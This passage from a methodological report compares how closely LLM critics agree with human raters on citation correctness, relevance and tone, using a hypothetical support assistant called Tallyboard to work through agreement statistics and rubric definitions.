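The distinction between objective and subjective criteria predicts agreement less well. Grammar seems objective, but it had the lowest agreement of the essay criteria, as it did for Chiang and Lee. Factuality also seems objective, but on LFQA, Jev matched the factuality label on 17 per cent of the answers on which all raters agreed and 46 per cent of those on which they disagreed. A habit shared by all the raters, such as giving the top level generously, fits this result better than random mistakes, which should have made the unanimous cases easier.

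For Tallyboard, this suggests that agreement should be better on the competitor criterion, which comes with a list and an explicit policy. Agreement on the tone criterion is harder to predict. Its levels name visible features, such as an offer of further help, which a critic should find. But if the staff who label the answers go by their sense of the house style instead, the critic will be applying a different standard, and agreement may be as poor as on "engaging" in PersonaChat.

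These patterns come from comparing criteria that differ in several ways at once. On the learners' essays, for example, the longer the sentence stating a criterion, the more accurate Jev was, without exception across the six criteria. Adding words is an implausible reason for higher accuracy, but six criteria are too few to separate the effect of length from that of content. Rao and Callison-Burch propose a more direct test in which the same essays are judged again with sample essays for each level and with grammar levels described by observable features.

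## Agreement studies of citation correctness

Raters judge citation correctness by comparing a claim with its source. Automated critics agreed with people on 56 per cent of citations in one large study and on 95 per cent of a sample in another. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as a correct citation.

### Four questions about a citation

"Correct" can refer to four things, and the Tallyboard answer does better on some than on others:

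| Question | The claim about 10,000 rows |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, the link opens a real page. |
| Does it support the claim? | In part, because the page grants 10,000 rows on the paid plan only. |
| Is it the right source to cite? | Yes if it is Tallyboard's current documentation, no if it is a customer's old forum post. |
| Does every claim that needs a citation have one? | No, the remark that Gridmark does it better has none. |

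Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided support further in *LegalCiteTrust*, a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports. They judged fidelity (whether the report describes the source correctly) separately from applicability (whether the source backs the claim built on it). A report can describe a statute correctly and still draw a conclusion that goes further than the statute does. When a model revised its reports using feedback only on whether the sources existed, it removed most of the nonexistent ones, but average fidelity and applicability fell for the court cases it kept. Both improved when the feedback also covered fidelity and applicability.

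Partial support also comes in several kinds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. They sorted the shortfalls into four types:

- Unsupported addition: the quotation backs only some of what the claim states.
- Scope inflation: the claim covers more people than the source does.
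- Strength inflation: the claim turns "should" into "must".
- Causal upgrade: the claim presents an association as a cause.

The Tallyboard claim is a case of scope inflation because it extends a paid-plan limit to all customers. In the clinical answers, most shortfalls were unsupported additions. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the aspirin recommendation it quoted did not include the week.

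A cited page can support a claim and still be the wrong kind of source for the subject. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search. The cited page failed to support the text in 30.6 per cent of citations, and 27.1 per cent of citations were to an unsuitable type of page, such as a personal blog on a medical topic. GPT-5 failed on support in 42.3 per cent of its citations but cited unsuitable pages in only 8.0 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on support in 12.3 per cent and cited unsuitable pages in 30.1 per cent. A company that checked only support would therefore prefer Claude Haiku to GPT-5 and miss that it cites unsuitable pages more often. To measure suitability, the critic in this study only classified each page's subject and type, and a fixed table supplied the score. Tallyboard could do something similar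 with a list of approved pages.

If a rubric also has a criterion for missing citations, as LLM-Rubric did, the rubric must define which claims need a citation. Tallyboard might exempt instructions such as "Open Settings", which the customer can check immediately.

### What exact matching can settle

A program can usually check whether a source exists without a critic. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, write reference entries for 931 scientific papers in BibTeX, a common bibliography format. They then compared 23,103 fields, such as title, year and page numbers, with bibliographic databases. Simple rules settled 93.6 per cent of the fields. A critic decided, for the other 1,472, whether the value was partly right, belonged to another paper or had no source.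 In a sample of 521 such verdicts, the critic matched a person on 80.4 per cent, with a kappa of 0.67.

The rules still required human decisions. Many papers exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, so the program accepted a match with any version. It also needed a list of 141 names for 40 journals and conferences. When only the first author's surname had to match, 90.7 per cent of author fields were correct. Requiring every surname to match lowered this to 79.6 per cent, and about a quarter of the entries no longer marked correct differed only in name formatting. Overall, 83.6 per cent of fields were correct, but only 50.9 per cent of entries had every field correct.

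An accurate reference entry shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used a word-matching program to find the passage behind an answer, and it ranked the right passage first in 69 per cent of cases. But in a set of scientific claims with human labels, passages that refuted a claim shared almost as many words with it as passages that supported it. Accurate quotations can also fall short of full support. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one to 98.0 per cent of its clinical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. For Tallyboard, a program that checked only whether the page exists and contains "10,000" would pass a claim that leaves out the paid plan.

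### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their citations, and claims without a citation count as unsupported.

Both measures need a rule for partial support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give each citation a value s of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none:

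weighted precision = Σ s / number of citations

weighted recall = Σ s / number of sentences

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, instead count partial support as a success for precision and as a failure for recall. Suppose a critic splits the Tallyboard answer into four claims: boards can be exported, Export is under Settings, the export handles 10,000 rows, and Gridmark does it better. Counting claims instead of sentences, the two rules give:

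| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit for partial support | 0.5/1 = 0.50 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |
| Full credit in precision, none in recall | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/4 = 0 |

The same answer thus has a precision of 50 or 100 per cent. A team also needs to look at both measures, because an assistant can keep its precision high by citing very little. Of the seven systems Li and colleagues compared, the legal product Farui had the most reliable citations, but its reports contained few of them and covered only about 40 per cent of what the tasks required.

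Getting from an answer to these figures takes three steps, each of which can change the result:

1. Split the answer into claims and match each citation to a claim. The clinical study credited a citation only to the nearest claim before it. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 mini had citations for 49.6 per cent of its claims. If each citation could cover the three preceding claims, the figure rose to 83.5 per cent, because this model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer.
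2. Fetch the source. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3 per cent of the cited web addresses, and forums blocked them most often. The critic also needs enough of the text. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only the opening of a passage multiplies the apparent rate of unsupported claims.
3. Judge support. The prompt that Thakur and colleagues used suggests putting "according to the citation" before the claim and asking whether the result is accurate.

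### The TREC comparison

The comparison used 45 systems and 36 queries from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which runs shared tests of search systems. In RAG, a model answers from passages it has retrieved. The queries came from Bing's search logs. The critic, GPT-4o, and trained judges from the US standards agency NIST labelled each sentence as fully, partially or not supported by the first passage it cited. They did not judge the other cited passages because that would have cost too much.

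For 22 queries, the human judges worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The kappas and the shares in the lower rows follow from the published label counts and agreement rates:

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentence and passage | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from person and GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
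| GPT-4o's "partial" labels that the person shared | 33% | 59% |
| "No support" according to people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Editing can inflate agreement because an unsure judge can leave the critic's label in place, which counts as agreement even though the judge might have chosen a different label alone. The figures fit this explanation, since agreement rose most on partial support, where judges have most reason to be unsure. Stark conflicts didn't become rarer. GPT-4o's label was full support and the person's was no support in 5.9 per cent of pairs judged from scratch and 6.3 per cent of pairs judged by editing. Some of the rise in agreement from 56 to 72 per cent may also come from the queries, which differed between the two conditions. If Tallyboard wants to validate its citation criterion, its staff should label the answers before they see the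 critic's verdicts.

GPT-4o was clearly more lenient than the NIST judges, but a more lenient label isn't always wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Where the NIST judge had also worked from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51 per cent of the time and the NIST judge's label 31 per cent. Some NIST judges had missed text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and sometimes labelled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's topic.

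If the additional person was always right, and GPT-4o and the NIST judges were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was correct on about 78 per cent of the from-scratch pairs and the NIST judges on about 70 per cent. Both assumptions are generous, because the first relies on one person's judgement, and GPT-4o and a NIST judge can make the same mistake.

Whole systems were easier to compare than single citations. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the systems by precision or recall, the human and GPT-4o rankings correlated with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. A critic of this quality could therefore help Tallyboard choose between two quite different versions of its assistant.

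### Eighty claims from research reports

Hwang and colleagues tested a newer critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on long research reports about computer science. At first, their experts chose which claims to check, and their choices often differed from the critic's. In a follow-up study, 15 researchers judged 80 claims chosen in advance, alongside excerpts from the cited sources.

The researchers agreed with the critic 69 per cent of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75 per cent of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. When they disagreed about full support, the critic was more lenient in 85 per cent of cases, or roughly 21 of 25 claims, which is too lopsided to be chance. The researchers were told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. For Tallyboard, the most likely error is therefore a "full" verdict on a claim that leaves out a condition,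 so staff should check a sample of the "full" verdicts as well as the failures.

Many of the confusing claims came from Elicit, a research assistant. Without them, agreement rose to 75 per cent on full support and 81 per cent on single citations. With only 80 claims, the original 69 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could explain the rise. The original figures are more relevant to a company, which can't exclude its assistant's unclear answers from the traffic it monitors. The study gives no human baseline for these claims, and two researchers might not have agreed with each other much more often.

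### Why other studies found higher agreement

Studies of clinical quotations, legal reports and search answers found much closer agreement. One of them, by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos. The table gives raw agreement as a percentage and kappa as a decimal, except for the human baseline on web search answers, which is Krippendorff's alpha:

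| What people judged | Items | Critic with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC answers, from scratch | 6,742 | 56%, 0.33 | – |
| Research reports, full support | 80 | 69% | – |
| Clinical quotations | 70 | 0.86 and 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Web search answers | 200 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Video search answers (Gemini 3 Flash as critic) | 102 and 101 | 90% and 95% | 88% |
| Legal reports, statute described correctly | 137 | 88%, 0.84 | 80%, 0.73 |
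| Legal reports, statute backs the claim | 204 | 86%, 0.80 | 88%, 0.83 |

Better models can't fully explain the difference, because the critic for the web search answers was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o that did much worse at TREC.

Sampling probably accounts for some of the gap. The TREC figure covers every sentence the judges labelled. The clinical and web search samples were stratified, with a set number of items from each category, and the video samples contained similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Such samples tend to raise kappa, which is low when one verdict is rare. They can also contain more easy cases. Of the 200 web search items, 140 came from the two ends of a five-level scale, full support and complete fabrication. At TREC, GPT-4o gave the difficult middle label to 36 per cent of pairs.

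The claims also differed in clarity. The clinical prompt required each claim to be a sentence that made sense on its own. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello removed claims shorter than 60 characters and claims that cited several videos. The TREC judges assessed whatever the systems wrote, including "her understanding of relationships evolved", which is hard to confirm or refute from any passage.

Access to the source may matter just as much. In the clinical study, the critic read the question, the claim and one or two quotations, typically of 100 to 200 characters each. TREC passages were usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, enough for people to overlook a sentence. But a critic that sees only a short quotation can judge only whether the quotation supports the claim, not whether the source does. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for evidence missing from the quotations.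 Including the claims for which it found that evidence raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. A rubric should therefore specify whether the critic judges the quotation or the page.

Finally, some of the raters knew the rules unusually well. Both annotators of the clinical quotations were among the paper's authors. In the legal study, the main expert had led the refinement of the rules that the critic followed. The critic agreed with this expert 88 per cent of the time on whether a report described a statute correctly, compared with 80 per cent for a second, less involved expert. This suggests that people and a critic can agree closely when they share detailed rules, but it doesn't show that an outsider would accept the verdicts.

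### Critics that flag different citations

The critic's strictness can change the reported failure rate severalfold. In a July 2026 study, Goo and colleagues ran five automatic verifiers on the same answers from scientific research agents, and the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. In the study of video citations, the share ranged from 3.7 to 18.7 per cent across three LLM critics. Not all critics are lenient. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one human annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast missed 14 that the same annotator rejected.

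Definitions add to the spread. Under the published categories, the claim about 10,000 rows would probably be treated as follows:

| Study | Likely label | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Partial support | Half credit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partial support, scope inflation | Not fully supported |
| Li and colleagues | Key omission and partial support | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
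| Seo and colleagues | Amplified, level 4 of 5 | Not a failure |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Overstated | Unsupported |

One missing condition could count as a complete failure or as no failure. In the legal scheme, it would lower the score twice, once for fidelity and once for applicability.

Even verifiers with the same definition flag different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of their verifiers on 300 cited sentences and measured agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations but only 0.27 to 0.30 on flagged ones. For example, if two verifiers each flag 10 of 100 citations and have 3 flags in common, they agree on 86 of the 100 citations. Their agreement is 2 × 83 / (90 + 90), or 0.92, on supported citations and 2 × 3 / (10 + 10), or 0.30, on flagged ones. If Tallyboard replaced its critic, the overall pass rate might hardly change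 while the list of answers to repair became largely different.

Human labels can show whether a verifier tends to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. On 208 human-labelled scientific claims, AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations, accepted 90 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 54 per cent of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46 per cent of the supported claims and rejected 92 per cent of the unsupported ones. For the strictest verifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, the figures were 25 and 97 per cent.

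These error rates can't also hold for the agents' answers. A verifier that wrongly rejects 75 per cent of supported citations and catches 97 per cent of unsupported ones would flag at least 75 per cent of the citations in any set. The DeBERTa verifier flagged at most 18 per cent of the agents' citations. A team that used these rates to correct the count for its own product would get a badly wrong result.

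Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold for a flag from human labels instead of relying on a verifier's own cut-off. People first collect n citations that they have found to be unsupported. The verifier gives each a score for how likely it is to be supported, and the team sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the one in position

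k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations it is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90. On average, the rule then catches at least 90 per cent of new unsupported citations, provided that they resemble the labelled ones.

That condition proved hard to meet. In the main test, the unsupported examples paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper, and the verifier gave them an average score of 0.20. Passages that were on the same topic as the claim, but that people had judged not to support it, averaged 0.50. A threshold meant to catch 90 per cent of the unrelated passages caught only 37 per cent of the same-topic ones. The Tallyboard citation is probably of the same-topic kind, since the page is about exports and contains the right number. The company would have to set its threshold using real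 citations that its staff had found faulty, because testing on claims paired with random help pages would make the critic look far more reliable than it is.

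## Agreement studies of relevance and tone

An assistant that searches before it answers can fetch a page unrelated to the question, or fetch the right page and then write about something else. Studies of document relevance examine the page, and studies of answer relevance examine the reply. Tallyboard's criterion concerns only the reply, but most of the evidence concerns pages, because search researchers have long needed human relevance labels to compare their systems.

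### Relevance of documents

LLM critics agree only moderately with people about how relevant documents are. In *TRUE* (2025), the kappa between LLM and human labels ranged from about 0.20 to 0.45, and it was higher when the researchers merged several grades into broader ones. Critics can also overrate documents. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), a critic judged 4,412 query-document pairs on several criteria. Its grade differed from the human one by at least two levels on 1,009 pairs, and was higher in 92 per cent of those. Some of the overrated documents were on the right topic but left out important details of the query. For example, a customer who wants to export a spreadsheet might get a page about importing one.

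Even matching labels don't show that the critic and the person relied on the same part of the page. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested this with two collections of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, in which people had highlighted all the text relevant to a query. Three small models judged whether articles were relevant. In a separate task, the researchers gave models six examples and asked them to extract the relevant text from articles that people had found relevant. These are the results for 2009:

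| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected | Extracted text that people had highlighted | Highlighted text that the model extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% | – | – |

Search systems had ranked the irrelevant articles highly. Llama accepted most of them as relevant, so it would appear best in a test with only relevant articles. It was just as unselective with passages, extracting more than half of the article in 81 per cent of cases. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered over several passages. In the longer articles, precision (the share of extracted text that people had highlighted) also tended to fall when only a small part was relevant.

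Saha and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini on the hardest cases, those on which neither of the other two models had ever exceeded 20 per cent precision. Its precision was 15 to 25 per cent, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others, and they attribute the difference to its stronger reasoning. But they had picked these cases because the other two models failed on them, so almost any third model would probably have looked better.

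The study shows that small models often pick out different text from people, though two people wouldn't highlight exactly the same sentences either. It doesn't show what led a model to its verdict, because the verdict and the extract came from separate prompts. Quotations requested in the same call as the verdict, as in Tallyboard's citation example, might reflect the critic's reasons more closely. Staff could check these quotations in long answers, where the relevant part may be a single sentence.

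### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

Critics can often tell which of two pages suits a query better, but scores from such comparisons don't carry over to another query. The best of ten useless pages can win its comparisons as clearly as the best of ten good ones. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, put the scores on one scale by adding yes/no criteria that are the same for every query. The method works in three steps:

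1. The critic reads the documents for a query in groups of ten and scores them relative to one another. From the differences, a Bradley–Terry model estimates a score θ for each document. It assumes that document i beats document k with probability σ(θᵢ − θₖ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
2. The critic answers five yes/no questions about each document.
3. For each query, a program finds the stretch τ and the shift α that best fit the yes/no answers. The calibrated score is τθ + α, and the probability that a document meets criterion c is σ(γ꜀(τθ + α − β꜀)).

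The third step comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare people who took different tests with some questions in common. Here, the documents take the test and the criteria are the common questions. The difficulty β is the score at which a document has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and γ describes how sharply the criterion separates documents around that point. On one group of search benchmarks, the program estimated these values:

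| Criterion | Question about the document | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Is it clearly about the topic of the query? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Information utility | Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Entity or detail match | Does it discuss the particular thing named in the query? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Direct answer | Does it answer the main question directly? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
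| Thorough treatment | Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

Suppose Tallyboard's help centre has a page on exports but nothing on payroll. The best page for a question on each topic might get a θ of 2, but the yes/no answers would distinguish the two cases. If τ is 1 for both queries, α might be 0 for exports and −4 for payroll, giving calibrated scores of 2 and −2. The export page then has an 82 per cent chance of counting as a direct answer, and the best page for the payroll question has a 4 per cent chance.

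To test the method, 46 paid annotators graded documents without seeing any existing labels or scores. Calibration raised the rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The first figure was bound to be low because uncalibrated scores have no common zero point. A harder test compared the calibrated score with a second panel of annotators on single documents. The score had a correlation of 0.79 with the average human grade, about the same as the second panel's 0.77.

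The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, and two of them were within one grade of each other 78 per cent of the time. They answered questions designed to resemble the critic's rubric, which probably helped the critic match their answers. Cohere funded the study and sells two of the 14 ranking programs it compares.

Calibration never changes the order of the documents for one query, so it can't help an assistant choose the best page for a question. Teams also don't always need the full method. When Schmidt and colleagues scored documents only by the share of yes/no criteria they met, they could distinguish about as many ranking programs as with the full method. The comparisons mainly helped to order documents that met the same criteria, which a pass-or-fail criterion such as Tallyboard's would not need.

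### Relevance of answers

People can agree very well on whether an answer is relevant if the definition is narrow. In *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as directly answering the question, adding context, or unrelated. They had to ignore whether the sources backed the sentence. Three people labelled ten answers in each of five languages, and they agreed perfectly in English, Spanish and Hindi. Agreement was lowest in French, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for several raters) of 0.63. Irrelevant sentences were uncommon, though (2 per cent of the English ones), so the annotators had few chances to disagree about them. Under this scheme, even a sentence like "If you need more, Gridmark does it better" would probably count as added context.

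LLM judges have a mixed record on relevance. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated the relevance of replies to people with a personal problem, and pairs of experts had kappas of 0.44 to 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.23 with the experts, while crowd workers reached 0.56. The criterion's wording may partly explain the low agreement, because raters had to consider both whether a reply was on-topic and whether it seemed "appropriate to the conversation", and a tactless reply can be on-topic but inappropriate. Tallyboard's criterion covers only whether the answer deals with the question.

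*PsychoSafe* (2026) studied how models refuse requests. Its critics agreed with people less on relevance than on whether the reply was a refusal or referred the user to outside help. The differences in score were mostly small. The selected critic was within one point of one human rater on 82 per cent of replies and of another on 90 per cent, and it scored relevance on average 0.18 and 0.28 points higher than the two raters did.

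Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, also found critics somewhat unreliable on relevance. Four LLM critics and three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages about mental health. The researchers averaged each answering model's scores over all the messages before measuring agreement, so the result shows whether critics and experts ranked the models alike, but not how often a critic misjudged a single reply. If almost every reply was on-topic, the models would have differed little in relevance, and even good critics might have ranked them inconsistently.

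Critics can agree much more closely with one another. In *RECOM* (2026), three LLMs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 on the relevance of 10,000 answers to questions from Reddit, but agreement between LLMs can't replace a comparison with people. Tallyboard can't assume that relevance is its easy criterion. To check, the staff need a sample with plenty of answers that miss the question.

### Tone as behaviour and as impression

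A tone criterion can describe features that a rater can point to in the text, such as a greeting, an apology or formal wording, or an impression, such as warmth or fit with a brand. Raters who disagree about whether an answer contains an apology can settle it by rereading the answer, but rereading may not help if they disagree about whether it is warm.

The best evidence on this difference comes from research on empathy. Kumar and colleagues took 200 conversations from four datasets, each with its own set of questions:

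| Dataset | Conversations | Typical length | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowd workers talk about a personal experience | 5 turns, 75 words | 3, on a five-point scale |
| EPITOME | Posts on Reddit and replies to them | 2 turns, 72 words | 3, on a three-point scale |
| Perceived Empathy | An account of a problem and one reply | 2 turns, 226 words | 9, on a seven-point scale |
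| Lend an Ear | Live chats in which a person supports a simulated partner | 13 turns, 385 words | 6, on a five-point scale |

Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three LLMs answered the questions. The main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received a few examples in its prompt. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa for some of the 21 questions. The first column has the middle value of the three pairs of experts, and the others compare Gemini and the crowd with the experts' median rating:

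| What the question asks about the reply | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Shows effort | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
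| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed best on behaviour with clear signs in the text, such as advice and questions. They also agreed fairly well on effort, even though it is an impression, perhaps because they took a long reply as a sign of it. They agreed less on paraphrasing, although it is a behaviour, possibly because the question also asked whether the paraphrase showed understanding. None of the 21 questions concerns greetings, apologies or formality, so applying the pattern to those is an inference.

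Kumar and colleagues conclude that LLMs are generally reliable where experts are. The experts' median kappa across the questions was 0.58. Their kappa was at least that high on ten questions, and Gemini reached 0.58 on nine of them. Gemini also reached it on six of the 11 questions on which the experts agreed less. Gemini had an advantage because it was compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is a steadier standard than one expert's rating. Gemini's kappa with the experts tended to be higher on questions where the experts' own kappa was higher (a correlation of 0.67), while the crowd's kappa showed little of this pattern (0.17).

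Asking more questions about impressions doesn't necessarily yield more information. On eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answer was largely predictable from their other answers. Asking whether a reply would make someone feel validated was nearly the same as asking whether it would make them feel affirmed or accepted. If Tallyboard scored warmth, friendliness and approachability separately, the three scores would probably all measure the same impression.

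### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three constructs: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened and who is to blame. Each construct combines three behaviours. A rater decides whether each behaviour is present and, if it is, rates its strength from 1 to 4.

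GPT-5.6 Luna answered posts from Reddit as itself, as a friend or as a therapist. Two counselling-trained experts rated 60 of these replies, and their agreement depended strongly on the construct:

| Raters compared (weighted kappa) | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
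| Average of lay raters with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures are rough because there were so few replies. The 95 per cent interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also used Qwen's scores to pick replies with both high and low endorsement, which tends to raise agreement on endorsement.

Lay raters often overlooked endorsement. Both experts found one kind of endorsement in 30 cases, but a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 18. The lay raters also considered the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A support assistant can also wrongly endorse a customer's claim in a friendly tone. If a customer writes that Tallyboard has deleted a board, "That sounds frustrating" acknowledges the trouble, while "You're right, we lost your board" accepts an explanation that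 nobody has checked. A rubric that rewards apologies should distinguish acknowledging the trouble from accepting the explanation.

### Tone in comparisons of coding assistants

Agreement on tone can look nearly perfect if the differences are large. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", the informal way in which users try out models on tasks of their own. Six graduate students compared pairs of coding answers and chose the one whose tone and style better suited a described user, either a beginner or an advanced developer. The researchers tested standard benchmark prompts and prompts rewritten to suit the user:

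| Raters compared on tone and style | Standard prompts: same choice | Standard prompts: kappa | Personalised prompts: same choice | Personalised prompts: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 98% | 0.94 | 23% | −0.10 |
| People with LLM critics | 88% | 0.75 | 47% | 0.12 |
| LLM critics with one another | 91% | 0.78 | 77% | 0.64 |

Of the seven qualities in the study, annotators agreed most about tone and style on standard prompts. But the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least two of three LLM critics agreed about the better answer overall, which removed many close comparisons. The sample also had only 24 standard and 8 personalised comparisons. A pair of annotators typically shared only about two comparisons for each kind of prompt, so each kappa is an average of pairwise values that mean little individually.

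The collapse in agreement on personalised prompts may have more to do with the task than with tone. These answers were longer, and some annotators admitted to skimming them. Annotators also had to judge for a user whose technical preferences they didn't always understand. Itzhak and colleagues call these results inconclusive. The critics agreed fairly well with one another on the same comparisons, but the researchers had selected for that agreement.

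### Whether low agreement is the critic's fault

When a critic and a person disagree about tone, it is tempting to blame the critic. The results for endorsement show why this can be wrong. Suppose the two experts' errors are independent, and treat their kappa r as a correlation. A perfect critic's correlation with the experts' average would then be

√(2r / (1 + r))

The limit is 0.94 for soothing (r = 0.80) and 0.76 for endorsement (r = 0.40). The two critics reached 71 to 76 per cent of the limit on soothing and 83 to 86 per cent on endorsement. Their slightly lower kappas on endorsement may therefore come entirely from noise in the experts' ratings, though 60 replies are too few to be sure.

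In other cases, more of the disagreement comes from the critic. Gemini's kappa was only 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions, while the experts' was 0.49. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two locally run critics on 300 responses, and its nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. When annotators agree this closely, differences between them can explain little of a large gap between people and critics.

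A third possibility is that the critic and the human raters apply different standards, each consistently. In *PsychoSafe*, the critic scored psychological grounding 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than the two human raters did. The researchers suspect that the raters compared the replies with psychological theory in general, while the critic judged whether a reply was reasonable given the little the user had written. They leave open which standard is better.

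Tallyboard can look for the cause by having two people label the same answers for tone, then relabel some of them a few weeks later. If the two people agree with each other but not with the critic, the critic's prompt or model needs work. If they disagree with each other but each gives the same labels both times, they have different standards, and somebody has to choose one. If neither labels consistently, the criterion is probably too vague to validate any critic against.

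### Whose judgement counts

Experts are the usual standard in empathy research because they agree with one another more than lay raters do. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts found this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something everyone goes through, but one crowd worker thought it validated the partner's emotions.

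Yet experts may not represent the people who receive the replies. On six of the Perceived Empathy questions, people who had asked for support agreed more with crowd workers (median kappa 0.33) than with experts (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that support-seekers and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Even so, a kappa of 0.11 is weak evidence that expert scores show how a reply makes someone feel.

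Customers don't all want the same tone either. Itzhak and colleagues had LLM critics compare GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on standard coding problems. The critics preferred GPT-5.1 on 91 per cent of the problems when judging on behalf of an advanced developer, but on only 3 per cent when judging on behalf of a beginner. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. These are LLM critics' opinions about invented users, but they show how much a judgment of style can depend on the intended reader.

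The right judge therefore depends on what the criterion is meant to measure. Tallyboard's criterion is that "the answer follows the house style", so the company sets the standard, and staff who know the style should supply the human labels. Crowd workers could label individual behaviours given clear instructions, but they can't know what sounds like Tallyboard. If the company wants to know whether customers feel well treated, it should ask them, because a critic's agreement with the marketing department doesn't measure that. For an assistant that talks to people in distress, experts should also check for harmful replies that users like, such as those that endorse a mistaken view of events.

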